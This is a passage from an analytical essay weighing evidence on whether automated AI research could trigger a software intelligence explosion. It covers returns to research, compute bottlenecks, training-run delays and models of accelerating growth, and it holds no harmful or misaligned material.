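Even the US figure rests on weak evidence. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, reanalysed the data, in which productivity grew 1.41% a year and research input grew 5.15% a year from 1948 to 2014. They estimated r at about 0.25, close to the original figure, but couldn't reject the hypothesis that research effort had no effect on productivity. Few people believe that hypothesis, but the reasons for rejecting it have to come from outside this data.

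### Estimates for software

Erdil and colleagues also estimated r for five kinds of software. SAT solvers look for values that make a logical formula true, linear programming finds the best plan under a set of constraints, and Stockfish is a chess program. The last column is simply the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research input.

| Software | Best estimate of r | Uncertainty | Simple division |
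|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 (90%) | 1.45 |
| Reinforcement learning (data efficiency) | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 (90%) | 1.66 |
| SAT solvers | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 (90%) | 4.17 |
| Linear programming | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 (90%) | 1.51 |
| Stockfish | 0.83 | standard error 0.15 | 2.4 |

Four of the five estimates are above 1, but only the interval for SAT solvers excludes values below 1. For each of the first four, Erdil and colleagues had only a single average rate of improvement, over a period of 4 to 21 years, and a count of the people who had published papers on the subject. With so little data, their estimates depend partly on the assumptions they started from.

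The data for Stockfish are far better, with 255 measurements of its strength and a daily count of the tests its developers ran. Stockfish is also the only case where the best estimate is below 1. Dividing the 55% annual growth in its efficiency by the 23% annual growth in its testing gives 2.4, almost three times the result of the full statistical fit. This division works only when both growth rates have become steady. Its failure where the data are best is worrying, because most estimates for language models use the same shortcut.

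Forecasters have still had to choose a value for r. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, uses a default of 1.25, based on results from Erdil and colleagues. In Forethought's 2025 analysis, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson give most weight to computer vision, which they consider closest to the systems that would automate AI research. They start with its r of about 1.4 and adjust for gains it omits. Better post-training and faster ways of running models multiply the gains from more efficient training, which might up to double r. New capabilities might plausibly double it again. After these adjustments, their best guess is 1 to 4.

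Eth and Davidson then reduce that range to about 0.5 to 2, because past researchers had ever more compute for experiments, and a software intelligence explosion would not have that growth. They conclude that an explosion is "at least decently likely" if AI fully automates the research.

That conclusion depends on the upward adjustments, which are judgements rather than measurements. Halving the computer vision figure without first raising it would give 0.7. The adjustment for new capabilities could lower r instead of raising it. Anson Ho of Epoch AI and Parker Whitfill point out that if the output of research is intelligence, that output has plausibly grown much more slowly than effective compute.

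### How the choice of inputs changes r

For language models, the estimate of r depends on the disputed rate of software progress. Cunningham and colleagues assume that software efficiency and research input have both grown 3× a year, so r is ln(3)/ln(3), or 1. If software had instead improved 10× a year, which is Ho's best guess, r would be ln(10)/ln(3), or 2.1.

The calculation also needs a figure for research input, which includes people and the compute they use for experiments. In November 2025, Ho and Whitfill estimated that OpenAI's spending on compute had grown about 3.7× a year since late 2022 and its staff about 2.3×. They gave compute two-thirds of the weight and staff one-third, in line with a rough guess at how AI companies divide their research budgets. With those weights, total research input grew about 3.2× a year. If software improved 3× a year, r was just under 1.

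That figure describes a company whose staff and compute grow together. If AI took over the staff's work while the compute for experiments stayed fixed, only a third of the research input would grow. Ho and Whitfill therefore divide r by three. The table extends their calculation to faster rates of software progress.

| Software progress per year | r when staff and compute both grow | Effective r when compute is fixed |
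|---|---|---|
| 3× | 0.95 | 0.32 |
| 6× | 1.6 | 0.52 |
| 10× | 2.0 | 0.67 |
| 30× | 3.0 | 0.98 |

If compute is credited with two-thirds of the input, the effective r therefore stays below 1 even if the estimated rate of progress is much higher. Software would have to improve more than 30× a year for r to pass 1. The weak point is the assumption that today's budget shares would still measure how much people and compute matter once AI labour became abundant.

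The high estimates of software progress also need to be paired with estimates of research input from the same period. Ho's 10× includes recent gains from post-training, but the OpenAI figures in the table mostly describe earlier years. Research input may have grown much faster since then. Cunningham and colleagues cite OpenAI's July 2026 report that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If input growth has sped up, combining a recent rate of progress with an older rate of input growth would make r look too high.

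Scale-dependent gains have a similar effect, because they come partly from larger training runs but are counted as the work of researchers. Cunningham and colleagues put the pre-training gains in Gundlach's results at about 2.5× a year at the largest scales and 1.5× at small ones. If research input tripled each year, r would be 0.83 at the large scale and 0.37 at the small one.

Other errors make the estimate of r too low. OpenAI uses ideas from universities and other companies, where research input has probably grown more slowly. Counting that outside work would lower the growth rate of research input and raise r. When Ho and Whitfill measured research input by the number of papers on language processing, their central estimate of r was higher for language models than for computer vision, and the whole 90% interval for language models was above 1. But that measure leaves out ideas borrowed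 from other parts of AI and the compute used for experiments. An estimate of r can therefore move across the threshold depending on whose work the analyst counts.

### The NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small model quickly, gives a closer view of the research. The hardware (eight H100 chips) and the target loss stay fixed, so progress has to come from software, and anyone can read the code behind each record. METR's April 2026 history of the contest covers 77 records over nearly two years, during which training time fell from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold improvement.

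Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, had earlier inferred strongly diminishing returns from the contest. At the time, 53 improvements had made training 23.5 times as fast, but progress had slowed markedly after the first 15-fold gain. He argued that a similar gain was likely to happen quickly only if AI became exponentially faster at research than people are now. He also pointed out that leading developers have needed about 5× more compute and 3× more labour each year to improve efficiency 3×. If many easy improvements remained, small increases in either should have been enough.

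Critics offered other explanations for the slowdown. It began around the time the contest's organiser joined OpenAI and stopped contributing, and for a while he didn't review new records either. Many of the early gains also came from published research that contestants only had to adapt, and they may have used up most of these ready-made ideas early on. Critics also argued that a small part of AI development should run out of improvements sooner than the whole. Kwa replied that the 53 improvements covered almost every part of the training process, and that the main things missing were larger scale and better data.

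He accepted that diminishing returns don't rule out very fast progress, and suggested an r of about 0.75 instead of 1 as the threshold for it.

METR's history supports the explanation about borrowed ideas. Ideas imported directly from papers or software libraries made training 6.7 times as fast, adapted ideas sped it up by another factor of 3.0, and ideas invented for the contest by a factor of 1.6. Only one of the first 20 records was based on an invention, compared with a third of the later ones. The contestants first caught up with existing research and then had to do more of their own.

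In July 2026, METR tried to measure how much work each improvement had taken. In interviews, two leading contestants estimated that six of their records, which together gave a 9.8% speedup, had taken about 140 hours. METR also had a language model estimate the hours each record took from its code and the discussion around it, then scaled up those estimates to match the interviews. Since early 2025, a 1% speedup has taken about 16 hours of work, worth roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. Before that, a 1% speedup cost about $200, largely because other people had already done much of the research.

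The effort needed for a 1% speedup then stayed roughly flat while training time fell from three minutes to about one and a half. In Jones's equation, this puts β, the rate at which ideas get harder to find, close to zero, so r, which is λ/β, would be extremely high. METR doubts that the effort would stay flat over a wider range, and one contestant it interviewed had spent 40 hours on a record that the language model estimated had taken about 7. Estimates this rough could easily miss a doubling in the effort needed as training time halved. Such a doubling would mean a β of 1 and an r no higher than 1.

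Another way to calculate r from the same figures gives a much less optimistic answer. Contestants had put in about $50,000 worth of work by early 2025, and another $200,000 worth after that made training about 2.3 times as fast. Cumulative effort grew fivefold, or 2.3 doublings, while efficiency doubled 1.2 times, so r was about 0.5. But if the earlier research that contestants borrowed had cost $1 million, cumulative effort would have grown by only about 19%, and r would be almost 5.

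The contest is therefore weak evidence for either side. It does show that each improvement can keep taking about the same effort to find after the ideas that are easy to borrow run out, which is evidence against Kwa's interpretation of the slowdown. But it provides little evidence about large models, where different improvements may matter, or about improvements in data, which the rules exclude.

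METR also tested AI agents on the contest. Each agent started from the March 2026 record and had a budget of up to $10,000 for running costs and experiments. The best two, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, found genuine speedups of about 1.5% and 1%. They were better value than human contestants up to budgets of about $3,300 and $2,300 respectively, but with larger budgets humans would have achieved more for the same money.

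The agents mostly adjusted existing settings, and the contest's maintainer thought many of their changes would be less useful for other models. An automated research loop would depend on how quickly agents run out of ideas, and they may run out sooner than people do. More copies of an agent would help little if they all found the same few improvements. However, both of these models are older than the leading models of late 2026, and METR thinks a better set-up would have wasted less money on experiments.

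### Would the loop have to be 5–10 times stronger?

In September 2026, Naam argued that the AI self-improvement loop would need to be roughly 5–10 times stronger to sustain itself. The chart illustrating his claim links to Cunningham and colleagues' model, but the gap in their calibration is much smaller. They put the gain at about 9% per ECI point, compared with the 15% needed, so the loop would need to be about 1.7 times as strong as it is.

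Most of the difference could come from how one interprets the productivity surveys. The 9% figure comes from spreading the fourfold gain that Anthropic's engineers reported over 16 ECI points and treating it as a gain in overall research productivity. But Cunningham and colleagues note that faster staff raise research output by less than their own speedup, because labour is only one input. METR's survey of technical workers also found a smaller gain of 1.4–2×.

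If staff account for a third of research input, as in Ho and Whitfill's calculation, a fourfold gain in staff productivity raises total research effort only about 1.6×, and a twofold gain raises it about 1.3×. These assumptions give almost exactly Naam's range. The table shows how many times stronger the loop would need to be if research input has grown 3× a year.

| AI's effect on research over 16 ECI points | Software improves 3× a year | Software improves 10× a year |
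|---|---|---|
| All research becomes 4× as productive | 1.8× | 0.8× (already strong enough) |
| Staff become 4× as productive | 5.3× | 2.5× |
| Staff become 2× as productive | 10.7× | 5.1× |

Naam's range is therefore a reasonable reading of the evidence if software improves 3× a year, and probably a better one than taking the fourfold gain at face value. But it isn't robust, because the gap shrinks by half with faster software progress and disappears on the most generous assumptions.

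Naam's figure is also less informative about a future in which AI does all the research. The surveys measure how much AI helps people who still choose the problems, check the results and do whatever AI can't. AI's contribution could rise sharply as it takes over those tasks. He says he could be wrong and that better data are needed.

Noah Smith, the economics writer who published Naam's essay, calls the case cogent but remains agnostic because it rests on many assumptions. In a note for METR (2026), Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, two of the economists behind the model, describe its calibration as "very loose" and a first draft. They see several ways an acceleration could fade but don't find the evidence for any of them overwhelming, so they can't rule out a long and rapid one.

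### Experiments that could narrow the range

Ho and Whitfill argue that analysts have got most of what they can from theory and historical data and would now learn more from experiments, partly because Jones designed his equation for economies in which research grows a few percent a year. Automated AI research could grow by several factors of ten within a few years. Taken literally, the equation implies that an unlimited number of researchers could make unlimited progress in five minutes, even though they would still have to wait for their experiments to finish. Even an r that fitted the past perfectly might therefore be wrong once AI research is automated.

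Ho and Whitfill propose an experiment that would measure the gains from better data and better algorithms separately. Patel and Han did much of this in 2026, though only with small training runs. Another experiment would give researchers randomly chosen amounts of compute and compare how much software progress they make. This would avoid a problem with historical data, in which staff, compute and software efficiency all grew together. A third would test whether algorithms discovered in small training runs still work in large ones. If they usually do, a shortage of compute would hold back research less.

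Randomising the budgets of human researchers would be expensive. Cunningham and colleagues suggest using AI agents instead, which would also measure the kind of labour that matters for the loop. It would be even cheaper to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or twice both. Their answers would be opinions, but nobody outside the companies has better evidence on how researchers and compute combine.

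Companies could also improve the estimates without running experiments, by publishing how fast their training efficiency has grown and how they divide research spending between staff, experiments and AI agents. No public data exist on the share spent on agents.

Ho and Whitfill don't expect experiments to settle the question. The most informative ones would test new algorithms at the scale of the largest training runs, and only a few companies have enough compute to do that.

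## Would limited compute or slow training runs hold back automated research?

A company that automated its research could run far more AI researchers than it had human ones, but the AI researchers would still need compute to test their ideas. If the stock of chips stayed fixed, progress might depend less on the number of researchers than on how many experiments they could run and how long each new model took to train.

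### Can labour replace compute?

The elasticity of substitution, written σ, measures how easily one input can replace another. If σ is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and plenty of one can make up for a shortage of the other. If σ is below 1, they are complements, and a shortage of one limits output even when the other is plentiful. In AI research, labour would be a good substitute for compute if researchers could work out by careful thought which of a hundred ideas was best and test only that one, but a poor substitute if they had to test all hundred anyway.

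Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, use a standard production function in which σ stays the same however much of each input a company has:

F = (γ·K^ρ + (1−γ)·L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ−1)/σ

F is total research effort, which replaces labour in Jones's equation. K is the compute for experiments, L is labour from people or AI, and γ sets the weight of compute. When σ is 1, the formula becomes F = K^γ · L^(1−γ).

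Suppose K and L both start at 1 and have equal weight. Automation then multiplies labour by 1,000 while compute stays fixed. If σ is 0.5, ρ is −1 and

F = 1 / (0.5 + 0.5/1,000) ≈ 2.0

A thousandfold increase in labour only doubles research effort, because the labour term has shrunk almost to nothing and the compute term sets the limit. If σ is 2, ρ is 0.5 and

F = (0.5 + 0.5 × √1,000)² ≈ 266

Here the labour term keeps growing, so there is no ceiling. The table gives the increase in research effort for other cases.

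| Elasticity σ | Labour × 10 | Labour × 1,000 | Labour × 1,000,000 | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8× | 2.0× | 2.0× | 2× |
| 0.7 | 2.4× | 4.5× | 5.0× | 5× |
| 0.83 | 2.8× | 10× | 24× | 32× |
| 1 | 3.2× | 32× | 1,000× | None |
| 2 | 4.3× | 266× | 250,000× | None |

Whitfill and Wu work out what an explosion would require once AI does all the research. If σ is above 1, the usual condition applies and r has to exceed 1. If σ is exactly 1, r multiplied by labour's share of research has to exceed 1. Ho and Whitfill assumed σ was exactly 1 in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), which is why they divided r by three.

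If σ is below 1, research effort has a ceiling, so growth can keep accelerating only if each discovery makes the next one easier to find. Whitfill and Wu think this condition is fairly implausible, because it would mean that even a fixed number of human researchers made ever faster progress.

These conditions describe the long run. At a σ of 0.95, the ceiling would be about 500,000×, so a company could make a great deal of progress before compute stopped it. How far σ is below 1 therefore matters as much as whether it is below 1. Tadepalli's model for GovAI leaves out experiment compute, so an acceleration that meets his two conditions could still run into this limit.

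### Evidence from four AI companies

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from the choices that OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek made between 2014 and 2024. Some of these companies are young, so there are only 27 yearly observations. A company that wants to do its research as cheaply as possible will use more compute per researcher when compute gets cheaper relative to wages. The easier it is to replace labour with compute, the stronger this response will be, so σ is the slope of the line

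ln(compute / staff) = σ · ln(wage / price of compute) + constant

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ at 2.6, with a standard error of 0.34, when they used raw compute as the input. That would make compute and labour strong substitutes. But useful experiments may have to grow as a company's models grow, so Whitfill and Wu also tried counting near-frontier experiments, meaning experiments close in size to the company's largest training runs. The estimate fell to −0.10. The theory doesn't allow a negative elasticity, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, extra labour would be useless without more experiments.

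An invented example shows how the same history can support both answers. Suppose wages stay the same, compute becomes ten times cheaper, and a company buys 100 times as much of it per researcher. This strong response to the lower price implies a σ of 2. Now suppose the company's largest training run also grew 100-fold. A near-frontier experiment uses 100 times the compute at a tenth of the price, so it costs ten times as much as before. The company still runs as many of these experiments per researcher, so it hasn't replaced any of them with labour despite the higher cost, which implies a σ of 0.

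It isn't clear which version is right. The raw-compute estimate uses better data, but if it were correct, accounting for the size of training runs shouldn't have changed the answer. The near-frontier estimate depends heavily on how much compute goes to research, which companies rarely disclose. Whitfill and Wu had only one figure, from a news report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024. They applied that ratio to every company in every year, which amounts to assuming that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed, so they acknowledge that the estimate could be badly wrong.

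They also varied the data and the method, and describe the results as similar each time. For DeepMind alone, where the wage data are best, the two estimates were 2.3 and −0.01. But a different way of calculating the price of compute lowered the raw-compute estimate to 0.89, with a standard error of 0.10, which puts it about one standard error below the threshold of 1. So even the version that favours an explosion doesn't firmly establish that labour can replace compute.

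### Could researchers get by with less compute?

Some sceptics rely instead on evidence from outside AI. Epoch AI pointed to an estimate of 0.7 for the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital in US manufacturing, which would cap the speed-up at about fivefold. In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Davidson responds that economists' estimates imply ceilings from 2× to 100×, and gives several reasons to think that the lower ones don't apply to AI research.

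Economists usually measure σ in cases where the ratio of labour to capital has changed about twofold, but automated research could change it by many factors of ten. They also measure the effect of having more workers, not smarter or faster ones. Davidson cites a survey of eight AI researchers, whose median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one. If they are right, matching the best human researchers would be enough to exceed the fivefold ceiling.

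AI researchers can also save on compute in ways that a factory manager can't save on machinery. They can run smaller experiments and extrapolate, as OpenAI did when it predicted some of GPT-4's properties from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute. With abundant AI labour, a company could also check every experiment for bugs before it starts, think harder about which ideas to test, and stop each run as soon as the result is clear.

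Better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs. If training becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability. Davidson thinks this defeats the original objection, which assumed that an essential input would stay fixed.

This last reply is weaker if experiments have to scale up with the best models. Suppose a useful experiment needs 1% of the compute of the largest training run, and a company has a third as much compute for research as for training. It can run 33 experiments. A tenfold gain in efficiency would let it run 330 experiments at the old level of capability. But if it also uses the gain to train a more capable model, an experiment at 1% of the new model's scale would need as much compute as before, so the company could still run only 33.

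Extrapolating from small experiments has a similar limit. In Whitfill and Wu's model, a company that can learn from experiments a thousandth of full size can run 1,000 times as many useful ones, but it gets that gain only once. To keep pace with an ever-growing AI workforce, researchers would have to learn from smaller and smaller experiments.

Davidson doubts that near-frontier experiments matter this much. Over the past ten years, the largest training runs have grown faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the world can now run far fewer experiments near that size. If such experiments were essential, software progress should have slowed. This argument is reasonable but not decisive. A leading company that spends 100 times as much on training can also spend 100 times as much on experiments, and so run as many near-frontier experiments as before. Also, if scale-dependent innovations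 account for much of the measured progress, larger training runs could have hidden a slowdown in the discovery of new ideas.

Josephson thinks a key dispute is whether the most important improvements carry over from small models to large ones or show their benefits only with a lot of compute. The GPT-4 result doesn't settle this, because OpenAI predicted how one training recipe would perform at a larger scale. That is easier than predicting that a method that underperforms in small tests will do better than the alternatives in large ones.

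The experiments on older improvements give mixed evidence on whether small runs can identify good ideas. Sparse attention made small models worse, so a researcher with only small experiments might have discarded it. But the Transformer beat its predecessor even in the smallest runs that Gundlach and colleagues tried, and its lead grew steadily with size. AI researchers might recognize an idea like that with little compute by testing it at several small sizes and extrapolating the trend.

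Some routes to better AI need few large experiments, such as improving scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools or work in several steps. Davidson argues that a company needs only one route that isn't limited by compute, and that it would reorganise its research around whichever made the best use of abundant labour. Such a reorganisation can take decades in the rest of the economy, but he thinks fast AI researchers could do it in days or weeks.

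He concludes that σ is most likely between 0.83 and 1, which would mean that limited compute has little effect early on but might stop an explosion later. "Little effect" is somewhat understated, since the table's results for those two values differ threefold once labour has grown 1,000-fold. His range is also a judgement about how fast research could go, not a measurement. He gives a 10–40% chance that effective training compute could rise 100,000-fold within a year without more hardware.

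Cunningham and colleagues point out that experiments are only one of the uses of compute that could hold research back, since companies also need chips to run the AI researchers and to train new models. If the AI researchers came to need fewer chips, a company could move the spare ones to experiments. But if experiments already had half the company's chips, this could at most double the compute available for them.

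### The wait for a new model

Even with plenty of compute, researchers have to wait for experiments to finish, and some discoveries depend on earlier ones. Ho and Whitfill mention an alternative to Jones's equation, by the economist Phil Trammell, in which the current quality of the software limits how much a sudden increase in research can achieve. Trammell's alternative is more realistic but harder to fit to data.

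The longest wait is usually for the training run. AI can't benefit from a better pre-training method until someone trains a model with it, and training a leading system took about three months in early 2025. If each generation of AI can design only a somewhat better successor, these waits could slow the whole cycle of AI improving AI.

In Forethought's 2025 analysis, Eth and Davidson argue that slow training runs would probably delay an intelligence explosion rather than prevent it, because developers can use efficiency gains to shorten training. If a run takes two months and training becomes 30 times as efficient, a developer could use a factor of three to finish in about 20 days and the remaining factor of ten to train a more capable model. Developers would have a strong reason to shorten runs, because a model that took months to train might be out of date when it was ready. In the meantime,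 they could improve existing models through scaffolding or short periods of further training.

In Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Davidson estimates that retraining would make the pace of software progress take about 20% longer to double. He guesses that, ignoring training, software would have to double about five times before the pace doubled. To double the pace of the whole loop, developers must also halve the training time, which they can do by using a sixth doubling to train an equally capable model with half the compute. In a more extreme case where one doubling would have been enough, training raises the number to two, so the delay is proportionally much larger when progress would otherwise accelerate sharply.

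This assumes that developers shorten their training runs gradually as progress speeds up. Davidson also modelled a more abrupt start, in which software progress is already about ten times faster than today but training runs haven't become shorter. To compare cases, he calculated how long software would take to become infinite in the equations, though this isn't a forecast.

| Software doublings needed to double the pace of progress | No retraining | First run takes 30 days | First run takes 100 days |
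|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 months | 16 months | 27 months |
| 3 | 5 months | 10 months | 16 months |
| 1.5 | 1.3 months | 3.2 months | 4.6 months |

A 100-day training run roughly triples the length of the explosion, and a 30-day run roughly doubles it, so the delay depends a lot on how long training takes when AI research becomes fully automated. Training runs have been getting longer recently, which suggests a slower explosion. Developers could choose shorter runs if long ones held them back too much, but Davidson warns that retraining could cause a much longer delay if they can't divide the work among enough chips.

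### Growth in rounds

The generation time is the length of one round of the loop, including the training run. Jones's equation leaves this time out, because in it every improvement speeds up research immediately. Ord instead treats progress as a series of rounds, where round n takes time Tₙ and adds ΔAₙ to AI's ability.

Each round adds only a finite amount, so ability can grow without limit by some date only if infinitely many rounds fit in before it. Ord proves that this kind of singularity happens exactly when two conditions hold:

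T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … adds up to a finite time

ΔA₁ + ΔA₂ + ΔA₃ + … grows without limit

The total time is finite only if the generation time shrinks towards zero fast enough. If the rounds take a half, a quarter, an eighth of a year and so on, they all fit into one year. If they take 1 year, then a half, a third, a quarter and so on, the times also shrink towards zero, but their total has no limit. Ten rounds take 2.9 years, a thousand take 7.5 and a million take 14.4. Only finitely many rounds then fit before any given date, so there is no singularity.

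Larger gains per round can't produce a singularity if the rounds get shorter too slowly. If round n takes 1/n years, there is no singularity even if every round multiplies ability by 2 to the power of its current value. Shortening round n slightly, to 1/n^1.01 years, produces a singularity even if round n adds just 1/n to ability.

Doubling times, which forecasters often track, can therefore mislead here. Suppose every round takes a month, and successive rounds multiply ability by 2, 4 and 16. The doubling time falls from a month to half a month and then to a quarter, as if progress were heading for a singularity. But only 12 rounds fit in a year, so ability stays finite.

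Ord thinks it highly unlikely that generation times, the time each AI takes to produce an improved successor, can get arbitrarily close to zero. An AI can redesign its own scaffolding in seconds, but if the underlying model doesn't change, the gains will probably run out soon. Better pre-training takes months, and developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-making technology could take decades. The ever-shorter training runs that Eth and Davidson describe would allow a singularity only if they could keep shrinking without limit.

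Suppose each round of research doubles AI's ability and takes half as long as the last, starting at six months. Without a floor on the length of a round, ability becomes infinite after a year. If no round can take less than a month, the rounds take 6, 3 and 1.5 months, then a month each. Ability is then 16 times its starting level after one year and about 65,000 times after two. Once the rounds reach the one-month floor, ability grows exponentially, by a factor of about 4,000 a year. If the gain per round also kept rising, ability would grow faster than exponentially but still be finite at every date.

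A minimum generation time therefore rules out a singularity, but not a very fast takeoff. Ord thinks growth could plausibly accelerate while AI brings the generation time down from human speed to machine speed, continue for a while as a much faster exponential, and then level off as AI's ability approaches some limit. He points out that even a constant tenfold speed-up, which gives a decade of progress every year, could be dangerous. He also suggests requiring leading companies to report their generation times, especially for pre-training and reinforcement learning.

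Mikhail Burtsev's *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* finds a related limit in a continuous model with a delay between an improvement and its effect on later research. The model also includes "frontier hardness", the rate at which further progress gets harder as capability rises. R is the strength of AI's feedback on research divided by this hardness. If R is above 1, small improvements amplify themselves, but their effect can grow at most R-fold per delay, however fast research becomes. With an R of 2 and a delay of six months, the limit is fourfold growth a year. Shortening the delay can raise this yearly limit, but adding researchers can't.

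The amplification can also end because further progress gets harder. As AI approaches the limit of what current methods can achieve, R falls below 1, although a new method could raise it again. In Burtsev's scenarios with a six-month delay, the time from AGI to superintelligence ranges from less than half a year to more than 50 years. These scenarios differ only in the strength of the feedback. Burtsev chose illustrative values for it because nobody has measured it directly.

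## Does improvement become steeply harder once AI passes human level?

Almost everyone in this debate accepts that AI research gets harder as it advances. Jones's equation already includes this, and progress can still accelerate if the supply of AI researchers grows faster than the difficulty. People who expect progress to stall soon after human level therefore have to claim either that research starts getting harder much more quickly at about that point, or that better software stops making AI much more capable.

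### What the claim requires

As long as r stays constant, each doubling of software efficiency takes 2^(1/r) times as much research effort as the one before. If r is 1.5, that is about 1.6 times as much, and the eleventh doubling takes about 100 times as much as the first. Progress still speeds up, because the first ten doublings let a company run about 1,000 times as many AI researchers on the same chips.

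For rising difficulty to outweigh the gains from better AI researchers, r has to fall. The table covers a case in which AI does all the research, adding researchers in parallel doesn't make each one less productive, r has been 1.5 so far, and the last doubling before human level took six months.

| r after human level | Next four doublings, in months | Time to 8× efficiency | Time to 1,000× efficiency |
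|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 1.5 | 4.8, 3.8, 3.0, 2.4 | 12 months | 21 months |
| Falls to 1 | 5.3, 5.3, 5.3, 5.3 | 16 months | 4.4 years |
| Falls to 0.5 | 7.7, 15, 31, 62 | 4.5 years | 656 years |
| Falls to 0.5 after five more doublings | 4.8, 3.8, 3.0, 2.4 | 12 months | 7.6 years |

If r falls from 1.5 to 0.5 at human level, this effectively prevents a takeoff that would otherwise take under two years. If r falls five doublings later, software becomes 32 times as efficient in the 16 months before the fall. So we can infer little about takeoff from an argument that r must fall eventually, unless it also gives a reason to expect the fall near human level.

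Alternatively, efficiency could keep doubling while each doubling adds less to what AI can do. Suppose the first doubling past human level adds 3 points on some capability scale, and each later one adds 20% less than the one before. Ten doublings would add about 13 points, and all later doublings together would add fewer than 2 more. The company would end up with a huge AI workforce that kept getting cheaper but was only modestly better than people.

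If capability rises with the logarithm of effective compute, each doubling of compute adds the same number of points, so faster doublings still mean more points per year. Capability flattens only if each doubling adds fewer points than the last.

### Linear on one scale, exponential on another

Whether the gains are shrinking can depend on how one measures them. Ord gives the example of chess programs, which have improved roughly linearly in Elo, the rating researchers usually use. But an Elo rating is the logarithm of a more basic quantity called strength, which is defined so that the odds of one player beating another equal the ratio of their strengths. A gain of 400 Elo points multiplies those odds by ten, so a program that gains 50 points a year improves linearly in Elo while its strength grows exponentially, by 33% a year.

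For AI in general, too, the shape of progress depends on how it is measured. Scores on the capability scale that Ho and colleagues built from many benchmarks rise in a nearly straight line, while time horizons grow exponentially over the same years, and neither measure is obviously the right one.

Even "harder" depends on the scale. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom called the difficulty of improving a system its recalcitrance, and wrote

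rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

where optimisation power is the quality-weighted effort that goes into the improvement. If r is 1.5, the work needed to double efficiency rises by 59% with each doubling. But each doubling also adds twice as many units of efficiency as the last, so the work per unit falls by 21%. One person could say that research is getting harder and another that recalcitrance is falling, and both would be describing the same record.

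Ord shows that if growth becomes infinite by some date on one scale, it also does so on a logarithm of that scale, because the logarithm of a quantity that grows without limit also grows without limit. This no longer holds if one of the measures has a maximum. For example, a system's average time between mistakes could become infinite on the date its accuracy reached 100%. Similarly, efficiency could grow explosively while ability in some areas levelled off.

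He also warns against reading too much into any stretch of data. If monthly growth went from 10% to 20% to 30% and continued in that pattern, it would stay finite at every date, even though the early figures look like the start of an explosion to infinity. Whether growth becomes infinite depends on returns at every future level, so measurements made below human level can't show what happens above it.

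### Do the general arguments point to human level?

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2022) compares research to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks. The easy fish are caught first, and the rest are deeper and warier. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) produced more than forty approved drugs in the United States, and by the 2000s it produced fewer than one. Thorstad accepts that AI would be better than people at mastering a large body of existing knowledge. But he argues that easy discoveries run out no matter who does the research, so AI researchers would face the same shortage.

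He says this may not matter much for a few steps beyond current knowledge, but even a slow decline in productivity becomes large when it compounds over many rounds of self-improvement. That is true, but the workforce also compounds, which is how progress accelerates in the table's first row. Medicine lacks this feedback because better drugs don't create more drug researchers, while better AI software adds to the workforce doing AI research. So although the record in medicine is good evidence that ideas get harder to find, it is weak evidence about whether a field that produces its own researchers would slow down.

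*From AGI to ASI*, by researchers mostly at Google DeepMind, reaches a more optimistic conclusion from similar data. Chipmakers needed an 18-fold increase in staff over four decades. A company with AI researchers could match that increase within hours by moving chips from other work, or within weeks by installing more. The report describes the growing difficulty of research as "perhaps only a minor friction", provided that AI becomes a useful researcher before progress stops.

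That comparison shows how quickly a company could add researchers, but not how much they would achieve. An 18-fold increase in cumulative research doubles efficiency about 21 times if r is 5, as it was for chip density, but fewer than two times if r is 0.4, as it was for crop yields.

Thorstad is more persuasive when he asks what justifies forecasting very fast growth for so long. He notes that in one of Bostrom's models, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 and approaches infinity at 18. If optimisation power is proportional to intelligence, growth like this requires recalcitrance to fall, because constant recalcitrance gives only exponential growth. Thorstad also cites a 1960 model of world population that fitted past growth with a curve reaching infinity in 2026. Population kept rising quickly for a while, but forecasters now expect it to level off at around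 11 billion, a change the model missed despite fitting the earlier data well.

Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen proposed a "complexity brake", arguing that the more science learns about intelligence, the harder it becomes to learn more. *Lossy self-improvement* (Interconnects, 2026), by the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, quotes a summary of the idea that also cites a peak in patents per thousand people between 1850 and 1900. Patents per person are a weak measure of difficulty, since they also depend on how many people do research and what they choose to patent. Developers have also made AI much more capable by adding compute and better data, often without understanding much more about intelligence.

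Lambert's own argument is more specific to AI companies. Rapid self-improvement, he argues, needs a loop that runs without outside help, produces larger gains each time and doesn't lose efficiency. He expects friction to prevent all three, so that progress looks more linear than exponential in hindsight. Agents are good at improving a single number, such as a model's loss, but the best researchers get many ideas to work together without damaging anything else. He says that over 90% of the challenge in post-training is getting the last 1–3% of performance.

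Lambert also expects each additional agent to contribute less. A researcher who directs three or four gets a lot more done. Some people can still benefit from 30 or 40, but few could think of 300 or 400 useful tasks a day. Having AI assign the tasks would solve part of this problem, though he thinks AI managers would soon have the same difficulty. Copies of similar models also tend to propose similar solutions.

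Duplicated work might make r fall, because r is λ/β in Jones's model and duplication lowers λ. If β is 0.6 and λ drops from 0.9 to 0.3, r drops from 1.5 to 0.5, even though ideas are no harder to find. When this happens depends on the number and variety of the agents rather than on how their intelligence compares with ours. A company could see r fall well before its AI reaches human level, or it could postpone the fall by training more varied models.

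### What chess and evolution can tell us

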